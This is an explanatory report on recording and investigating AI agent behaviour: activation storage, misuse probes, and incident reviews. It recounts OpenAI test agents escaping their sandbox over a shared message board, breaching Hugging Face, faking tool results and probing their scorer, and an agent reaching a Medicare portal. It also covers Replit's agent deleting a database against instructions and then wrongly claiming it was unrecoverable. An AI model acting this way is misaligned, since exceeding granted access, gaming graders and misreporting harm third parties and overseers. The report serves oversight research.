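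An operator with an open-weight model can record both the model's stated reasoning and its activations. The operator usually has to modify the serving software to save activations as the model runs, and needs someone who can train and test probes. This might be worthwhile for a bank that already runs its own models, but rarely for a small shop that uses an agent to handle refunds.

### The cost of storing activations

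Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, and each layer outputs 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, saving all these outputs takes

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

or about 1.3 MB for every token. For 10,000 tokens, that is 13 GB. The refund run is almost exactly this long, since its four model calls processed 9,992 tokens of prompts and answers in total. Much of that is repetition, and if the shop saved each token's activations only once, it would need about 4 GB. At 1,000 such conversations a day, it would still fill 4 TB of storage daily.

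| What the operator stores | Per token | For 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of all 80 layers | 1.3 MB | 13 GB |
| Outputs of one layer | 16 KB | 164 MB |
| Scores from 100 probes | 200 bytes | 2 MB |
| Token IDs | 4 bytes | 40 KB |
| Score from one probe | 2 bytes | 20 KB |

Even the 13 GB leaves out some of the computation, such as the attention weights between tokens. A looped model could need more storage if the operator saved the output of every pass through a layer.

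Probe scores take up almost no storage, but they measure only what somebody chose to measure before the run. If the shop had logged a deception score for every token, it couldn't later use those scores to tell whether the model had noticed the date on the policy.

An operator who runs its own model can keep the exact token IDs and the model version, then recompute activations when needed instead of storing them for every run. Feeding the same tokens through the same weights produces the same activations, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Sampling adds no randomness because the model processes recorded text instead of choosing new words. The investigator can then save the activations of one disputed run and apply a probe that didn't exist when the run took place. This works only if the record includes the complete reasoning text and the prompt exactly as the model received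 it, without summaries or truncated tool results in place of the originals.

### Probes in production

Companies use probes on live traffic, mostly to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes that look for attempts to use Gemini for cyberattacks, and reports that the work informed probes now running in products. Existing designs had trouble with inputs much longer than the training examples, so the researchers developed new ones. Anyone planning to use probes on agents should test them on long inputs, because an agent's prompt grows with every step.

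Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic combine probes with separate classifier models in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Lightweight checks screen every exchange and send only the suspicious ones to a stage that uses more compute. They report a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, with a fortieth of the compute of their baseline classifier. Part of the saving comes from the probes, which add very little computation because they use activations the model has already computed.

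At least one company other than the large AI developers has used probes. The interpretability company Goodfire reported in 2025 that the Japanese company Rakuten was using them to detect personal information in users' messages.

These systems all detect a type of content and trigger a response to it, but none is designed to explain why an agent chose one action over another. The reasoning documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lists no probe scores among the data operators receive, so even if a provider's probe had been triggered during the refund run, the shop's trace would probably not show it.

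## What records showed in incident investigations

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. As the models' provider, OpenAI had records of most of what the agents did and wrote, including their full reasoning text. It still took OpenAI nine days to connect its agents to the break-in.

### Who had which records of the Hugging Face incident

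The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software vulnerabilities. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. They used Artifactory, the service that supplied their software packages, as a message board, and some reached the internet. They entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

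Investigators at Hugging Face could read only the company's own records of the attack. They reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous agent was responsible, but couldn't tell which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's daily totals add up to 17,613 actions, starting on 9 July, according to the blogger Dubach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already gone to the police when it disclosed the attack on 16 July, but still didn't know who was responsible.

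| Record | Who could read it | What it established |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's event log | Hugging Face | What the intruder did there and when, but not whose agent it was |
| Security alerts | OpenAI's responders | Unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network |
| Message board | OpenAI, and outside investigators from late July | What the agents told one another |
| Agent transcripts | OpenAI, and outside investigators from late July | Most of each agent's actions, tool results and reasoning text |

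OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the agents on 20 July by comparing records. OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* explains that OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. No trace ID connected the two companies' logs, so the companies had to match them using a few shared names and keys.

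### The outside investigation

OpenAI then let three outside researchers, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, examine its records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

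The figure of 1,200 is more reliable than the figure of 700. It is close to the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI found with a simple text search for the board's address, whereas the 700 comes from a language model that read the transcripts and judged which agents had joined the attack.

The first set of records was also incomplete. On their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. To check the selection, they took a random sample of board messages, picked out the 15 about Hugging Face, and looked for the agents that had written them. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the selection covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied a larger set of transcripts, in which the investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely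 author. Anyone given a selection of logs after an incident could run the same check if they have a second record to sample from.

Some gaps remained:

- The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time for each action. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. Ordinary OpenTelemetry spans would have included the times.
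- When an agent's container restarted, its transcript lost the most recent activity.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained enough access to alter it. The investigators think this is unlikely but can't rule it out.
- OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, and the new server started without the old messages. OpenAI preserved the old storage, but the investigators saw just one transcript from before the rebuild.

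The agents faked tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. However, OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the graders and monitors read a different log from the one OpenAI gave the investigators.

The agents showed no such interest in disguising their reasoning text, which was the more revealing record. In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents may not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who had seen an agent mapping out what it could do rather than trying to break things. But in the transcripts, agents often acknowledged that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," which an event log at Hugging Face couldn't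 have contained. Reasoning text can leave out what drove a decision, but a statement like this is good evidence that the agent had registered the limit.

### What supports the judgment about motive

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed.

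Their best argument is that the agents could already produce correct "flags" without solving the tasks. A flag is a piece of data that an agent submits to pass a task, as proof that it broke into the target. The agents had worked out how to produce flags within hours of starting the message board, but they didn't use them because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, but an agent that believed it did would have little use for an answer key and a strong reason to find out how the scorer worked. Many of the agents had also concluded that their tasks were impossible, and if so, there was no legitimate solution to steal.

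The investigators also report counts. They had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list each agent's apparent reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
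| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Since 97 of the 100 agents had the first reason and 89 had the second, at least 86 had both. The claim about the main motive therefore depends on a further classification by the same model, which listed the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators warn that these two motives were often hard to separate and that they had no time to check the classifications closely.

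The 100 agents all joined within one hour, so they may not represent the 700. GPT-5.6 Sol, which classified them, also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as harmless.

One of OpenAI's own counts fits the scorer explanation and doesn't depend on interpreting motives. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents that looked for another way to pass were evidently the ones stuck on a task. Extra time could explain part of the effect, though, because agents that were allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board.

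Investigators could have tested the explanation directly with a replay, by telling some agents that the scorer ignores transcripts and seeing whether they still looked for information about the scorer. But about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted, so the investigators couldn't query it. The scorer explanation still seems more likely, and the unused flags support it more strongly than the percentages do.

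### Alerts that people saw

The transcripts went largely unread while the agents were running. OpenAI did monitor reasoning text at the time, but mainly for its internal coding agents and not for research runs. Its staff nevertheless saw signs of trouble well before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
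| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, evidence that someone had administrator access to Artifactory | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
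| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

Hugging Face cut the agents off about two days after they entered its production systems. OpenAI received the alert that led to its response more than eight days after the agents got in, and 22 days after the alert of 27 June. The later alert came from agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, not at Hugging Face, so if the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face recognised the server name.

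Responders already knew in late June that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, so missing records don't explain the delay. OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or understand its significance. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes this as missing and failing to act on several warning signs. OpenAI says more mildly that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

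No agent told a human what was going on, though a search of the transcripts found between three and six that considered it.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of reasoning text to training and evaluation runs. It claims the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its detection of this behaviour after studying the incident, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the system raises. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, so the more important change may be a new rule that staff should pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

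### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August, 44 to 74 days later, and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

OpenAI discovered the June event in August, so some record of it must have survived. Most likely, nobody had read the record before then, or someone had read it without recognising what the agent had reached. OpenAI was reviewing the reasoning text and actions of millions of past runs that summer, and that review could have turned up the access. The dates alone aren't enough to establish whether it did, what the agent saw or changed in the portal, or why it went there.

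OpenAI told the government between 10 and 40 days after the discovery. Better logging wouldn't have shortened that part of the delay. The delay matters because the government has to check the portal's own records to find out independently what the agent did, and those records may no longer exist.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his production database, even though he had told it to make no further changes. Lemkin posted screenshots of his conversation with the agent, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and promised stronger separation between test and production databases. The case is known mainly from these public accounts.

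Lemkin could read the conversation, while Replit could presumably also read the platform's logs and the agent's full prompts. Their statements establish that the deletion happened and that Lemkin later recovered the data. Lemkin noticed the missing database himself while working on the application, so detection probably took far less time than in the OpenAI cases.

The agent's statement that it had panicked is the most quoted evidence, but also the weakest. The model wrote it after the deletion, when Lemkin was upset and asked for an explanation, and it could have produced the same words whatever the cause. The agent also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the database.

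To explain the deletion, an investigator would need the prompt for the model call that requested it. The instruction to make no changes may have dropped out of the context by then, or the model may have ignored it. An earlier tool result could also have led the model to act as if the database were empty. An investigator can't tell from screenshots of the conversation which of these happened, or which permission let the command run. Solozobov's low score for this incident therefore doesn't show what Replit had in its own logs.

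### Agents under test and agents serving customers

Replit's agent was working for a customer, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure their full abilities. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. These were OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, but they are a good reason not to assume that a customer-service agent would behave like the July agents.

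A company whose customer-service agent got into another company's systems would usually have to investigate without the agent's full reasoning text, using its own traces and whatever records the provider agreed to share.

### The limits of case reports

All three cases became public because somebody noticed and disclosed them. If an agent reads a file it shouldn't but breaks nothing, the incident may never be reported. The reported detection times are also skewed toward quick discoveries, because incidents from the same summer that take a year to discover are not yet known.

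The companies concerned supplied most of the evidence. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about $400,000 in free use of its models for the analysis but paid them nothing else, and they say they disclosed any important removals OpenAI made. But OpenAI chose the period they examined, could remove non-public information, and let them quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning text. The investigators admit they were aware of not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They didn't check OpenAI's report. They also didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, which METR considers part of a full investigation. According to The Decoder, METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and this one had six days on OpenAI's premises.

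None of the cases has a comparison group. The alert of 27 June looks decisive in hindsight, but OpenAI doesn't report how many similar alerts its staff had correctly dismissed. The analysis of motives has the same weakness. If agents that stayed out of the attack were just as interested in the scorer, that interest can't explain why the others joined. Few agents on the message board can be used for this comparison, because more than 90% of the 533 active there when the attack began soon took part. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in these tests never used the board, so their transcripts would be a better source for the comparison.
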